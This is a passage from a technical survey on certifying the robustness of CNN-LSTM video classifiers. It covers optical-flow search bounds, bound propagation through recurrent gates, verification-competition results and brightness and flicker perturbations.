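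For the cooperative game, DeepGame gets its upper bound from Monte Carlo tree search, which plays many random games and returns more often to the moves that have gone well. This search is certain to find the optimum once it has explored the whole tree, but Wu roughly estimates that the tree has $50{,}000^{100}$ nodes for an ordinary photograph and $1{,}000^{20}$ for the small images in her tests. On one handwritten digit, the upper and lower bounds on the maximum safe radius were 2.84 and 0.012, more than a factor of 200 apart. A five-frame clip has many more input values than such a digit.

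### The upper bound: a gradient estimated pixel by pixel

For video, Wu and Kwiatkowska replace the Monte Carlo search with a gradient-based search. It changes each flow in a direction that should increase the network's loss, which grows as the network becomes less confident in the original label. The search repeats this step until the label changes, and the distance travelled in flow space is then an upper bound.

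The gradient has two factors, which correspond to the two parts of the network. The convolutional part turns a frame into features $\eta$, and the recurrent part turns the features into a classification with loss $J$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial o_t} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} \odot \frac{\partial \eta}{\partial o_t},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays entry by entry. Neither factor comes from backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a neural network. The method changes the pixel at position $(m,n)$ and measures what happens to the features and the loss. It also extracts the flow $\delta^{(m,n)}$ between the original frame and the same frame with that one pixel changed. With a superscript for values after the change, the estimates are

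$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} \approx \frac{J^{(m,n)} - J}{\|\eta^{(m,n)} - \eta\|_p}, \qquad \frac{\partial \eta}{\partial o_t} \approx \frac{\|\eta^{(m,n)} - \eta\|_p}{\|\delta^{(m,n)}\|_p}.$$

If changing a pixel raises the loss by 0.02, moves the features by 0.5 and produces a flow of size 0.1, the factors are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and 0.5/0.1 = 5. Their product is 0.2, the same as 0.02/0.1. The change in the features cancels, so the estimate is the change in loss per unit of flow. The program actually uses the distance between frames instead of the distance between features, on the grounds that each frame's features depend only on that frame, but this distance cancels too. When the loss hardly responds to such a small change, the program uses the network's raw scores, or logits, instead of the loss.

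A frame of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176 such trials. Wu reports about 30 minutes per frame, or roughly 28 trials a second. The gradient alone takes around two and a half hours for a five-frame clip.

The estimate describes the effect of changing a pixel's brightness, but the search moves pixels, which can have a very different effect. In a patch of uniform colour, moving a pixel slightly leaves the picture the same, but brightening it does not. The effect of brightening a pixel also does not determine whether its flow vector should point further left or right. The search may therefore use much of its distance on changes that barely affect the label.

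This loosens the upper bound, but the bound remains valid as long as the network gives the final clip a different label. However, the search may stop improving while the bound is still well above the true radius. Monte Carlo tree search eventually finds the optimum, but Wu's chapter on video doesn't prove that the gradient search does. Her claim that the two bounds converge is therefore better supported for the lower bound than for the upper one.

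### The lower bound: A* search

To prove a lower bound, a search must rule out every smaller change. Wu and Kwiatkowska use A*, a standard algorithm for finding cheapest paths, which grows a tree from the starting position. A leaf of the tree is a position that the search has reached but not yet explored further. For each leaf $s$ with flows $O_s$, the algorithm computes

$$f(s) = \|O_s - O(V)\|_p + h(s).$$

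The first term is the distance from the original flows, and the heuristic $h(s)$ estimates the remaining distance to the nearest goal, which is a clip with a different label. In each iteration, the algorithm takes the leaf with the smallest $f$, tries every possible move from it and adds the results to the tree as new leaves.

The bound depends on the heuristic being admissible. According to the textbook section *3.6 Informed (Heuristic) Search*, an admissible heuristic never overestimates the distance to the nearest goal. Suppose the search has three leaves, with estimates of 4, 5 and 7. Any path to an undiscovered goal must pass through one of them, and no estimate is too high, so the nearest goal is at least 4 away, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

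This is why one can stop the search at any moment and still have a valid bound. As the algorithm replaces the leaf with the smallest estimate, the minimum over all leaves tends to rise, and on a finite grid it eventually reaches the grid radius. The argument fails if the heuristic is inadmissible, because a leaf with an estimate of 4 might lead to a goal at distance 3. Wu notes that in the image version, A* with an inadmissible heuristic no longer gives a lower bound, although any label-changing image it finds still gives an upper bound. In her attacks on images, she deliberately inflates the heuristic to find adversarial examples sooner.

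### Results on two clips

The experiments use DeepVideo, the video counterpart of DeepGame, on the VGG16-LSTM classifier for UCF101. VGG16 keeps its ImageNet weights and passes the output of its last pooling layer to the LSTM. Dense layers then produce the class probabilities. Wu reports an accuracy of 99.15% on the training videos and 99.72% on the test videos. The computer had NVIDIA Titan Black graphics cards.

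Wu and Kwiatkowska show how the bounds change for two clips. All distances in the table are in L2. The last two rows express them as an average change per flow component (the root mean square), assuming five frames per clip, two components per vector and flows measured in pixels.

| | HammerThrow | FloorGymnastics |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, after 20 iterations | 5,670.31 | 2,100.45 |
| Lower bound | 52.95 | 146.61 |
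| Iterations for the lower bound | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Upper bound divided by lower bound | 107 | 14 |
| Average change at the upper bound | 8.9 pixels | 3.3 pixels |
| Average change at the lower bound | 0.08 pixels | 0.23 pixels |

At the upper bound, the network labels both clips as front crawl, with 99.86% confidence for the hammer thrower and 97.04% for the gymnast. An average change of nearly nine pixels per component is large for an adversarial example. The network may withstand changes almost this large, or the gradient search may have missed much smaller changes that fool it. In a third clip, the network relabels a long jump as floor gymnastics with 86.10% confidence, though pictures of the flow before and after the change look nearly the same. Wu gives no distance for this clip.

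The bounds move towards each other on both clips but remain far apart. Results on two clips are also weak evidence about the other 13,318 in UCF101. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives a certified accuracy.

The long running time would make that figure hard to obtain. Each iteration of A* takes minutes, and as the tree grows, the lower bound can take hours to rise. At one minute each, 1,000 iterations take almost 17 hours. Wu ran the HammerThrow search with different numbers of flow entries that could change, and the bound rose faster when there were fewer. DeepGame has the same difficulty on images. With a fixed number of iterations, the gap between its bounds on a handwritten digit widened as the number of features rose from two to ten.

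### Is the heuristic admissible?

For video, Wu and Kwiatkowska set the heuristic to one grid width, which is not admissible because it can overestimate the remaining distance. Suppose a search in L2 has moved one entry by three steps, so the distance from the original is $3\tau$. Moving a different entry by one step brings the distance to $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\,\tau$, or about $3.16\tau$. That move adds only $0.16\tau$ and may change the label. The grid width in L2 is $\sqrt{n}\,\tau$, which is $224\tau$ for one flow with 50,176 entries. If the move does change the label, the heuristic overestimates the remaining distance more than a thousandfold.

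The other norms do not help. In L1, a move adds at most $\tau$ to the distance, while the grid width is $50{,}176\,\tau$. In L-infinity, the grid width is only $\tau$, but once one entry has moved by a step, moving a second entry by a step adds nothing to the distance.

The mistake may still be harmless, because the heuristic is the same for every leaf. Adding a constant to all the estimates does not change their order, so A* explores the positions from the nearest outwards, as it would with no heuristic. The pseudocode in Wu's thesis then returns the distance of the current leaf without the heuristic. That distance is a valid lower bound on the grid radius as long as the search keeps every leaf and does not return to positions already explored.

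DeepGame's heuristic has a related problem. The heuristic is the safe distance around the current image, computed from the confidence margin and the Lipschitz constants, but the game measures distance from the original image. If the current image is 3 from the original and safe within a distance of 1, a label change at right angles to the existing change could be only $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$ from the original, whereas the estimate is $3 + 1 = 4$. As a safeguard, however, DeepGame raises the lower bound only after exploring an entire level of the tree.

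### How far 1,000 iterations can reach

The number of possible moves is a much more serious problem. A single flow has 50,176 entries, counting one per pixel. Each can go up or down, so there are 100,352 possible first moves, each leading to a position at distance $\tau$. An exhaustive search has to explore all of these positions before any at a greater distance. At one position per iteration and one minute per iteration, this takes about ten weeks.

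If we generously assume that the program classifies every new leaf as soon as it creates it, the first iteration rules out all the single changes. The nearest remaining possibilities are about five billion changes to two different entries, at distance $\sqrt{2}\,\tau$. An iteration creates at most 100,352 leaves, so 1,000 iterations cover at most about 100 million clips. The lower bound therefore cannot exceed $1.41\tau$ after either 1,000 or 1,500 iterations. For the reported values to come from an exhaustive search, the step would have to be at least 37 pixels for HammerThrow and 104 for FloorGymnastics.

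Steps that large give no useful guarantee, because Theorem 1 subtracts half the grid width from the grid radius to allow for changes between grid points. For one flow in L2, half the width is $112\tau$. Subtracting this from a bound of at most $1.41\tau$ gives a negative number for every step size, so an exhaustive search of this length yields no certificate. With four flows and two components per vector, both the number of moves and the amount subtracted would be larger.

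Evidence in the thesis also suggests that the flow search was not exhaustive. In an experiment where each move brightens one whole frame, the lower bound stays at 387.97 for the first five iterations. This value implies that each move adds one level, because adding one level to each of the 150,528 numbers in a colour frame gives an L2 distance of 387.98. Wu explains that the bound pauses because the clip has five frames to try. An exhaustive search should behave this way, so an exhaustive flow search with 100,352 equivalent moves should pause for 100,352 iterations. But Wu presents the pauses as a difference between the brightness and flow bounds, and writes that the lower bound may initially rise at every iteration.

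The search may have been restricted to a few flow entries, as in the scaling experiment, where the number of entries varied. The restriction would have to be severe. Even with a step of one pixel and only two entries free to change, about 8,800 grid points lie within a distance of 52.95, and 1,000 iterations with four moves each could not create that many. Alternatively, one move may have changed many entries together. Either way, the bound would cover only the changes that the search allowed, not the whole L2 ball. The program may also have discarded some leaves, in which case the bound is not sound. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the step size for the flow experiments or the number of entries that could change in the two clips, so their text does not show which of these happened.

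Wu describes all manipulations within the lower bound as "absolutely safe", but the published search does not support this for the full set of flow changes. The values 52.95 and 146.61 are better read as results for a smaller, unstated set, if they are sound at all.

### What the Lipschitz constants already prove

If the Lipschitz condition on the step size holds at the original clip, and we again treat distances in flow and in video as equal, then the condition alone guarantees, before any search, that every flow within one grid width, or $224\tau$, is safe.

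In 1,000 iterations, exhaustive search reaches $1.41\tau$, less than one per cent of that distance. In the earlier example with a step of about 0.0009, the search would have ruled out changes up to about 0.0013, but the Lipschitz constants had already ruled out everything up to 0.2. The search could extend the certificate only after passing $224\tau$, the distance at which all 50,176 entries have moved by one step. With so many dimensions, practically the whole certificate has to come from the Lipschitz constants.

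Wu acknowledges that her methods assume a known, though not necessarily tight, Lipschitz constant. She names FastLin/FastLip, CROWN and DeepGO as techniques for estimating it, but reports no value for the VGG16-LSTM. If the scores are class probabilities, the margin is at most 1, so a safe radius of 52.95 requires the two Lipschitz constants to add up to no more than 0.019, and a radius of 146.61 requires no more than 0.007. Moving the flows by one unit could then change the probability of a class by less than two percentage points in the first case and less than one in the second. The network may well be that stable around these two clips, but a certificate requires a proof that covers every step of the LSTM and all 16 weight layers of VGG16, or at least those left after removing its classifier.

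## Carrying bounds through the frame network and the recurrent network

Wu and Kwiatkowska's search runs the classifier on one altered clip after another. Bound propagation instead covers the whole perturbation set at once. It uses the bounds on each layer to compute bounds on the next, and these hold for every clip in the set. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, no clip in the set can change the label. This method needs no grid or separate Lipschitz constant, and the amount of computation does not depend on how many clips the set contains. However, the bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

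### Intervals and lines through the frame network

A convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels. If each pixel $x_i$ lies within $r_i$ of a middle value $m_i$, then the sum $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ lies within $\sum_i |w_i|\,r_i$ of $\sum_i w_i m_i + b$. The next step in VGG16 is usually a ReLU, the function $\max(0,y)$, which turns the lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ into $\max(0,l)$ and $\max(0,u)$. Interval bound propagation applies these two rules layer by layer, with a similar rule for pooling, and takes little more computation than running the network twice.

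The limits are always valid but often far too wide. Suppose a filter subtracts a pixel with a value of 60 from its left-hand neighbour, which has a value of 100, and each may change by up to 5 levels. The interval for the difference is 30 to 50. If the only permitted change is to brighten both pixels equally, the difference is always 40, but two separate intervals don't capture the fact that the pixels change together. The excess also compounds across layers. If the absolute weights of each filter add up to 2, the 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 can multiply the radius by $2^{13}$, or 8,192.

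Linear bounds preserve more of this information. For each number in the network, the program stores two linear functions of the input, one that is never above the number and one that is never below it. A convolution adds and scales such functions without any loss. A ReLU causes loss only if its input $y$ can be either negative or positive. In that case, with $l < 0 < u$,

$$\alpha y \;\le\; \max(0,y) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(y-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

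Suppose $y$ lies between −2 and 6 and the next layer computes $\max(0,y) - 0.5y$. The true range of the result is 0 to 3, but interval arithmetic gives −3 to 7. The upper line for $\max(0,y)$ is $0.75y + 1.5$, so the result is at most $0.25y + 1.5$, which never exceeds 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the lower line $\alpha y$ cancels the second term and gives a lower limit of 0, so both limits are exact. With $\alpha = 1$ the lower limit is −1, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is −3, the same as the interval limit. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether a proof succeeds.

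### From the score back to the frames

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, extended linear bounds to recurrent networks, and describe their method as the first to give guarantees for them. Their simplest example is a plain recurrent network without gates. It computes its state $a_t$ from the previous state and the current frame $x_t$,

$$a_t = \sigma(W_a a_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

and each class score is a weighted sum of the entries in the last state.

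The calculation runs backwards from a score. To bound the score from above, the program replaces $\sigma$ with an upper line wherever the weight in front of it is positive and with a lower line wherever it is negative. The bound is now linear in the previous state and the last frame. Repeating the step removes the earlier states one by one, until only the frames and the fixed starting state are left:

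$$F(x_1,\dots,x_m) \;\le\; \beta + \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t\cdot x_t .$$

A line bounds $\sigma$ only over a known range of inputs, so the program first needs limits on the input of $\sigma$ at every step. It can find these limits by treating each step in turn as the output and tracing it back to the start. This takes $1+2+3+4+5 = 15$ backward steps for five frames and 465 for 30 frames.

Now let each frame vary within a distance $\epsilon$ of its original $x_t^0$, measured in the $p$-norm. The largest value the bound can take is

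$$\beta + \sum_{t} w_t\cdot x_t^0 + \epsilon\sum_t \|w_t\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

For L-infinity, $\|w_t\|_q$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The network is certified at $\epsilon$ if the lower bound on the right class is above the upper bound on every other class. A binary search looks for the largest such $\epsilon$.

Ko and colleagues call the perturbations "uniform across input frames", meaning that every frame has the same radius, since the formula gives each frame its own ball and adds up the worst cases. If the same disturbance hit every frame, the last term could shrink to $\epsilon\,\|\sum_t w_t\|_q$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a pixel has a coefficient of 3 in the first frame and −2 in the second. Separate disturbances can add $0.1\times(3+2) = 0.5$ to the bound, while a shared one can add only $0.1\times(3-2) = 0.1$. The lines remain valid for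 a shared disturbance because it is a special case of separate ones, but recomputing them for the smaller set might tighten them further.

The method can also restrict the disturbance to some frames, leaving only their terms in the sum. For text, this shows how much a single word can change before the label changes, and for video it could show which frame a classifier depends on most.

Wu's guarantee assumes Lipschitz constants, and she names FastLin/FastLip and CROWN among the techniques for estimating them. According to Ko and colleagues' table of earlier methods, neither handled recurrent networks in its published form. CNN-Cert handled convolutions and pooling but not recurrence. CLEVER works on recurrent networks, but it only estimates a local Lipschitz constant, so its score carries no guarantee.

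### Products of gates

An LSTM is harder to bound because its gates multiply each other. The input gate $i_t$, forget gate $f_t$ and output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids of weighted sums of the frame's features and the previous hidden state, so they lie between 0 and 1. The candidate $g_t$ is a tanh of such a sum and lies between −1 and 1. They combine into

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad a_t = o_t\tanh(c_t),$$

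where $c_t$ is the cell state and $a_t$ the hidden state. Each unit of the LSTM therefore has three products at every step. A sigmoid or a tanh alone depends on one variable, and a line on each side can enclose it. The product $i_t g_t$ depends on two variables, the inputs of the sigmoid and the tanh. Its graph is a curved surface, which needs a plane above it and another below it over a whole rectangle of inputs. Ko and colleagues call this coupling cross-nonlinearity.

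A simple way to obtain such planes uses only the ranges of $i$ and $g$. Suppose $i$ lies between 0.4 and 0.5, and $g$ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then $i-0.4$, $0.5-i$ and $g+0.1$ are never negative, so neither are the products $(i-0.4)(g+0.1)$ and $(0.5-i)(g+0.1)$. Multiplying them out gives

$$0.4g - 0.1i + 0.04 \;\le\; ig \;\le\; 0.5g - 0.1i + 0.05 .$$

The two planes are at most 0.02 apart, whereas the interval for the product, −0.05 to 0.05, is 0.1 wide. Replacing $i$ and $g$ with linear functions of their inputs makes the bound linear in the features and the previous hidden state, so the backward calculation can continue. Planes fitted directly to the product of the sigmoid and the tanh can be tighter because they avoid one round of approximation, but finding them is a harder optimisation problem.

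### How quickly the cell state spreads

The effect of recurrence is easiest to see with plain intervals. Let $c_0 = 1$, and let $f$ lie between 0.8 and 0.9 at every step, with $i$ and $g$ in the same ranges as above. The product $ig$ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, so after one step the cell state is between 0.75 and 0.95.

| Step | Lowest cell state | Highest cell state | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
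| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.905 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.8645 | 0.4745 |

If the three gates can take any values in their ranges, all of this growth is real. The highest value after three steps occurs when $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $g = 0.1$ in every frame, and the lowest when $f = 0.8$, $i = 0.5$ and $g = -0.1$. Requiring the gates to have the same values in all three frames would not narrow the range.

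A brightness change, however, moves the gates together. Suppose a number $s$ between −1 and 1 describes the brightness of the whole clip, and in every frame $f = 0.85 + 0.05s$, $i = 0.45 + 0.05s$ and $g = -0.1s$. The individual ranges are the same as before, but brightening raises the forget gate and lowers the candidate, so the two effects largely cancel. The cell state after three steps then lies between about 0.594 and 0.615, a width of 0.022. More than 95% of the earlier interval's width comes from ignoring the link between the gates. If $g$ instead rose with $s$, the effects would reinforce each other and the true width would be 0.45, almost as large as that of the earlier interval.

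Links between frames can also cause cancellation. Hold $f$ at 0.85 and $i$ at 0.5, and let only $g$ vary between −0.1 and 0.1. The cell state after three steps depends on the candidates through

$$0.36125\,g_1 + 0.425\,g_2 + 0.5\,g_3 .$$

The width is 0.257 if the frames vary separately, and 0.087 if one brightness change raises $g$ in the first and third frames and lowers it equally in the second. So knowing that frames share a perturbation tightens a bound only if the perturbation pushes the cell state in different directions at different times or through different gates.

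With these fixed gate ranges, the width would keep growing but never exceed 1. In a real LSTM, the gates also depend on the previous hidden state. As the interval for that state widens, the gate intervals widen too, which in turn widens the interval for the next hidden state. The hidden state always stays between −1 and 1, so its bounds cannot grow without limit, but a bound of −1 to 1 on every unit holds for any clip and so gives no information about the one being certified.

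### Zonotopes, polyhedra and star sets

Later methods mostly differ in how they record these links. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Cert-RNN, a 2021 method that passes zonotopes through a plain recurrent network or an LSTM. A zonotope represents each number as a middle value plus multiples of shared variables that range from −1 to 1. In the filter example, the two brightened pixels become $100 + 5\alpha$ and $60 + 5\alpha$, and subtracting them leaves exactly 40. Every nonlinear function adds a new variable for its approximation error, so the zonotope's description gets longer with each layer and each frame. The survey reports that Cert-RNN gave tighter bounds than POPQORN and ran at least 19 times faster. It also lists Abstractive Recursive Certification, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron.

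Prover, by Ryou and colleagues (2021), uses polyhedra, which are regions enclosed by planes. It finds candidate planes for the LSTM's products by sampling and optimisation, then corrects them so they hold over the whole region. It keeps several candidates for each product and uses gradient descent to find the mixture that best helps to prove the property. This is the same idea as choosing the slope $\alpha$ for a ReLU. A plane that fits the surface closely everywhere may be less useful than one that fits closely where the two class scores are nearly equal. Ryou and colleagues applied Prover to speech, motion-sensor data and images read as sequences.

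A star set has the form

$$\Bigl\{\,c + \sum_{i} \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q\,\Bigr\},$$

where $c$ is the central input, each $v_i$ is a direction in which it may change, and the inequalities limit the combinations. If the inequalities only keep every $\alpha_i$ between −1 and 1, the set is a zonotope. Further inequalities can cut off combinations that cannot occur, at the cost of solving linear programs to read off the limits. For ReLU networks, a program can also split the set wherever a ReLU changes sign and obtain exact results, although the number of pieces may double at each split. The curved gates of an LSTM rule out this exact method.

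Pal and colleagues (2023) used star sets to check networks that estimate a battery's charge or a turbine engine's remaining life from a series of sensor readings. These networks output a number, so the aim is to prove that sensor noise cannot move the estimate outside set limits. This is related to certifying a video label, but each time step contains only a few sensor readings, whereas a frame of colour video has 150,528 values.

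### Recurrent and video networks in current tools

By 2026, several general verification tools list support for recurrent networks. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the current version of NNV, a MATLAB tool based on star sets. Its feature table lists recurrent networks, which the previous version introduced, along with sigmoid and tanh activations, but its list of supported layers does not include an LSTM. The new version adds networks that read time series of varying length, and 3D convolutions for video. Its video method, called VolumeStar or VideoStar, certified seven of ten clips for a 3D CNN that classifies four-frame videos of handwritten digits.

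NNV3 also has a probabilistic mode that only needs to run the network on many samples, so it works with any architecture and could in principle be applied to a CNN-LSTM. In a test on the object detector TinyYOLO, it used 9,230 calibration samples per property to guarantee, with 99.9% confidence, that the output for a new random input would fall inside the computed set with a probability of at least 99.9%. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate and is of little use against an attacker, who can search for inputs in the remaining 0.1%.

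The annual competition for verification tools, VNN-COMP, shows which networks the field tests. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists 25 benchmarks, none of which contains a recurrent network or a video classifier. One benchmark includes networks for video streaming, but these choose the bitrate and do not take the images as input. Another uses convolutional networks to predict the remaining life of aircraft components from time series.

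The 2026 edition had 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes no recurrent networks. One benchmark without a description, smart_turn_multimodal_2026, may involve video. Its name matches *Smart Turn Multimodal*, a network of about 20 million parameters that uses sound and video to predict whether someone has finished speaking. The video half is R3D-18, a 3D CNN that reads the last 32 frames, about one second. If the benchmark uses this network, VNN-COMP now includes video, but the video half is not recurrent.

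The tool α,β-CROWN won both tracks in 2026. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into easier ones, and tunes the slopes of its bounding lines by gradient ascent. In the track with the undescribed benchmark, it scored 600 points, the maximum for six benchmarks, so no other tool beat it on any of them. But the score is relative to the best tool and counts counterexamples as well as proofs, so it does not show how many of the 50 problems were certified, if any.

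α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, another leading tool, also list recurrent networks among the architectures they support. The competition has not tested this support in its last two editions, at least not in any benchmark with a published description. That matters because verification programs contain bugs. In the 2026 regular track, eight of the 13 tools returned at least one answer that the organisers judged incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and NeuralSAT had 94.

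No one appears to have certified a complete CNN-LSTM on real video by propagation. Tumlin and colleagues name Wu and Kwiatkowska's game as the only formal verification of video classifiers before VideoStar. They may have missed other work, and they describe the game as restricted to optical flow although it also considers brightness. But they work on this problem and have good reason to know the most closely related work.

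### The size of a VGG16-LSTM

In Wu and Kwiatkowska's classifier, the last pooling layer of VGG16 passes $7 \times 7 \times 512 = 25{,}088$ numbers per frame to the LSTM, or 125,440 for five frames. If the LSTM had 512 units, like Carreira and Zisserman's, it would have about 52 million weights but only 1,536 gate products per step, or 7,680 for the clip. VGG16's convolutional layers apply 13.5 million ReLUs to each frame, or almost 68 million for five frames. The gates need more complicated mathematics than the ReLUs, but most of the computation would be in the frame network.

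One could skip VGG16 and certify the LSTM for small changes to the 25,088 features. This would be much easier, but the certificate would apply to feature vectors instead of videos. To certify robustness to brightness changes or noise, one would still have to prove how far they can move the features, which means analyzing VGG16's 13 convolutional layers.

VNN-COMP includes VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The 18 problems range from changing one pixel to changing all of them, and the tools have six hours in total. Including a network in a benchmark shows only that tools can attempt it. Results on much smaller networks suggest how hard it would be to get a useful certificate. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen prepared seven-layer convolutional networks trained to be certifiable. On CIFAR-10, whose images contain 3,072 numbers, the standard-width network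 had 83.54% accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. A wider version had 85.37% accuracy but only 60.28% certified accuracy, and α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 14.33% of the problems even with 1,000 seconds for each.

A clip of five colour frames at 224 by 224 pixels contains 752,640 numbers, 245 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Wu and Kwiatkowska's VGG16 also uses ordinary ImageNet weights, which were not trained to keep bounds tight. The published methods therefore seem unable to certify this network against independent changes of 2 levels in every pixel of such a clip.

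Memory is also a problem. Storing a linear bound for each of the 25,088 features in terms of every pixel takes about 3.8 billion coefficients per frame. At four bytes per coefficient, the upper and lower bounds together need 30 gigabytes, but the graphics card that ten of the 13 tools ran on in 2026 has 24. Working backwards from the LSTM's gates takes much less memory, since 512 units have only 2,048 gate inputs per step. But the program still needs limits for millions of ReLUs before it can draw their lines, and taking these limits from plain intervals saves time but makes the lines looser.

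The bounds need so many coefficients largely because every pixel can vary separately. If one number describes the brightness change of the whole clip, a linear bound on a feature needs only one slope and one constant. One bound on each feature of a frame then takes 25,088 slopes and as many constants, instead of 3.8 billion coefficients.

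## Brightness and other changes shared across frames

Brightening a whole clip by the same amount changes every number in it, but the change has only one free parameter. If $V$ is the clip, $\mathbf{1}$ a clip of the same size filled with ones, and $B$ the largest change allowed, the perturbation set is

$$\{\,V + b\,\mathbf{1} \;:\; -B \le b \le B\,\}.$$

These clips lie on a straight line through $V$. A convolution maps straight lines to straight lines, so one can calculate exactly how much brightening changes each output of a network's first layer.

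### One change or many

A first-layer filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, plus a constant. If every pixel changes by the same $b$, the sum changes by $b\sum_i w_i$. If the pixels change separately, the worst case gives each change the sign that suits its weight. The largest possible changes are therefore

$$B\,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\Bigr| \ \text{ (shared)}, \qquad B\sum_i |w_i| \ \text{ (separate)}.$$

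With weights of 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, and $B = 0.1$, the shared change moves the sum by at most 0.02, while separate changes move it by up to 0.14. The brightening does not affect the output of an edge filter whose weights add up to zero. If all the weights have the same sign, shared and separate changes have the same maximum effect.

When the light flickers, each frame has its own offset, so the bound sums the weights within each frame and then adds up the absolute values of those sums. Suppose the weights 0.5 and −0.4 apply to one frame and 0.3 and −0.2 to the next. The bound is then $0.1\times(0.1+0.1) = 0.02$, the same as for constant brightening. If the two positive weights apply to the first frame and the two negative ones to the second, the bound is $0.1\times(0.8+0.6) = 0.14$. The second kind of filter detects changes over time, and flicker can disturb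 it as much as independent noise can. In a CNN-LSTM, the frame network processes one frame at a time, so its bounds are the same for flicker as for constant brightening, and the two cases differ only once the features reach the LSTM.

After the first layer, a method preserves the link between pixels only if it tracks $b$, which linear bounds do and plain intervals do not. Storing an upper and a lower line in $b$ for every ReLU that VGG16 applies to a frame takes only about 216 megabytes.

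With one parameter, it is also practical to split the range of $b$ into, for example, 100 pieces and certify each separately. The bounds are tighter on a short piece because fewer ReLU inputs change sign within it. Five frames with separate offsets would need $100^5$ pieces, or ten billion, for the same resolution. For still images, *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) reports certificates two to three orders of magnitude larger than those from a baseline that converts the change into a pixel norm. Splitting the input range enlarged them by a further 100 to 300%.

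### Clipping, contrast and gamma

Real brightness changes cannot push a pixel below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). If the first pixel in the example is already at 1, brightening the clip by 0.1 raises only the other three, and the sum changes by $0.1\times(-0.4+0.3-0.2) = -0.03$. This is larger in magnitude than the bound of 0.02 from the shared formula. A proof that ignores these pixel limits is therefore not sound for clips with very bright or very dark pixels.

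The effect of clipping is easy to repair. In a clip stored in whole levels from 0 to 255, each pixel reaches 0 or 255 at a whole value of $b$. Cutting the range from −5 to 5 at the whole numbers therefore gives ten pieces, and the altered clips form a straight line within each. Clipping can also be added to the network itself, since on the 0-to-1 scale it equals $1-\max(0,\,1-\max(0,x))$, which is just two ReLUs.

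A contrast change multiplies every pixel by $1+c$ and so adds a second parameter. With $|c| \le C$, the filter's sum moves by at most

$$C\,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i x_i\Bigr| + B\,\Bigl|\sum_i w_i\Bigr|.$$

If the four pixels are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7 and $C = B = 0.1$, this is $0.008 + 0.02 = 0.028$. If each pixel could vary separately within the range these changes allow, the bound would be 0.216. Some methods use such looser bounds. For example, *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) considers contrast changes of ±10% and brightness changes of ±1% on handwritten digits, together with a small rotation. It splits the rotation range and encloses the images from each part in a box, which lets each pixel vary separately.

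Haze is a special case of a combined contrast and brightness change. *DeepCert* (2021) models it in still images as $(1-\epsilon)x + \epsilon C_f$, where $C_f$ is the colour of the fog. With white fog and $\epsilon = 0.1$, every pixel becomes $0.9x + 0.1$. This lowers the contrast by 10% and adds 0.1 to every pixel value, so a certificate for $C = B = 0.1$ covers it. No values need clipping, because each result lies between the original colour and the fog's.

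Gamma correction, which raises each pixel to a power $\gamma$, is not linear in its parameter. Black and white stay fixed while the greys move by different amounts. If $\gamma$ ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, a pixel at 0.1 varies between 0.079 and 0.126. For a fixed pixel value, $x^\gamma$ is a convex curve in $\gamma$, so a chord lies above it and a tangent below it. In this example both lines stay within 0.003 of the curve. A proof can use these lines as it would the linear bounds on a ReLU, and shorter ranges of $\gamma$ reduce the error.

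### Flicker

Brightening every frame by the same amount leaves optical flow unchanged, but flicker creates false motion. In the earlier example, a step of 5 levels with a gradient of 10 levels per pixel creates a false motion of half a pixel. When the light brightens, the false motion is to the left where brightness rises from left to right, and to the right where it falls. A bright object therefore seems to swell, then shrink when the light returns to normal.

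A constant brightening can change the VGG16-LSTM's label even when the optical flow stays the same, because it changes the output of every first-layer filter whose weights do not sum to zero.

A network can ignore a uniform brightness change by subtracting the clip's average brightness before the first layer. $V$ and $V + b\mathbf{1}$ then become the same input, so the label is the same for every $b$, as long as no pixel value leaves the valid range. Subtracting each frame's average does the same for flicker. The network can then no longer use overall brightness to classify the clip, which may reduce its accuracy.

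Flicker is also a known way to attack video classifiers. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) add one colour offset to every pixel in a frame and vary the offset from frame to frame. They also produce the flicker physically, with a lamp in the scene. The attacker controls only three numbers per frame, or 90 for a 30-frame clip. A certificate against this attack would have to allow the red, green and blue channels to change separately, which a certificate for grey flicker does not do.

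### The brightness bound for HammerThrow

Wu and Kwiatkowska also applied their search to brightness. For the HammerThrow clip, they report a lower bound of 548.68 in L2 after 10 iterations. This is not directly comparable to the flow bound of 52.95 for the same clip because the units are different.

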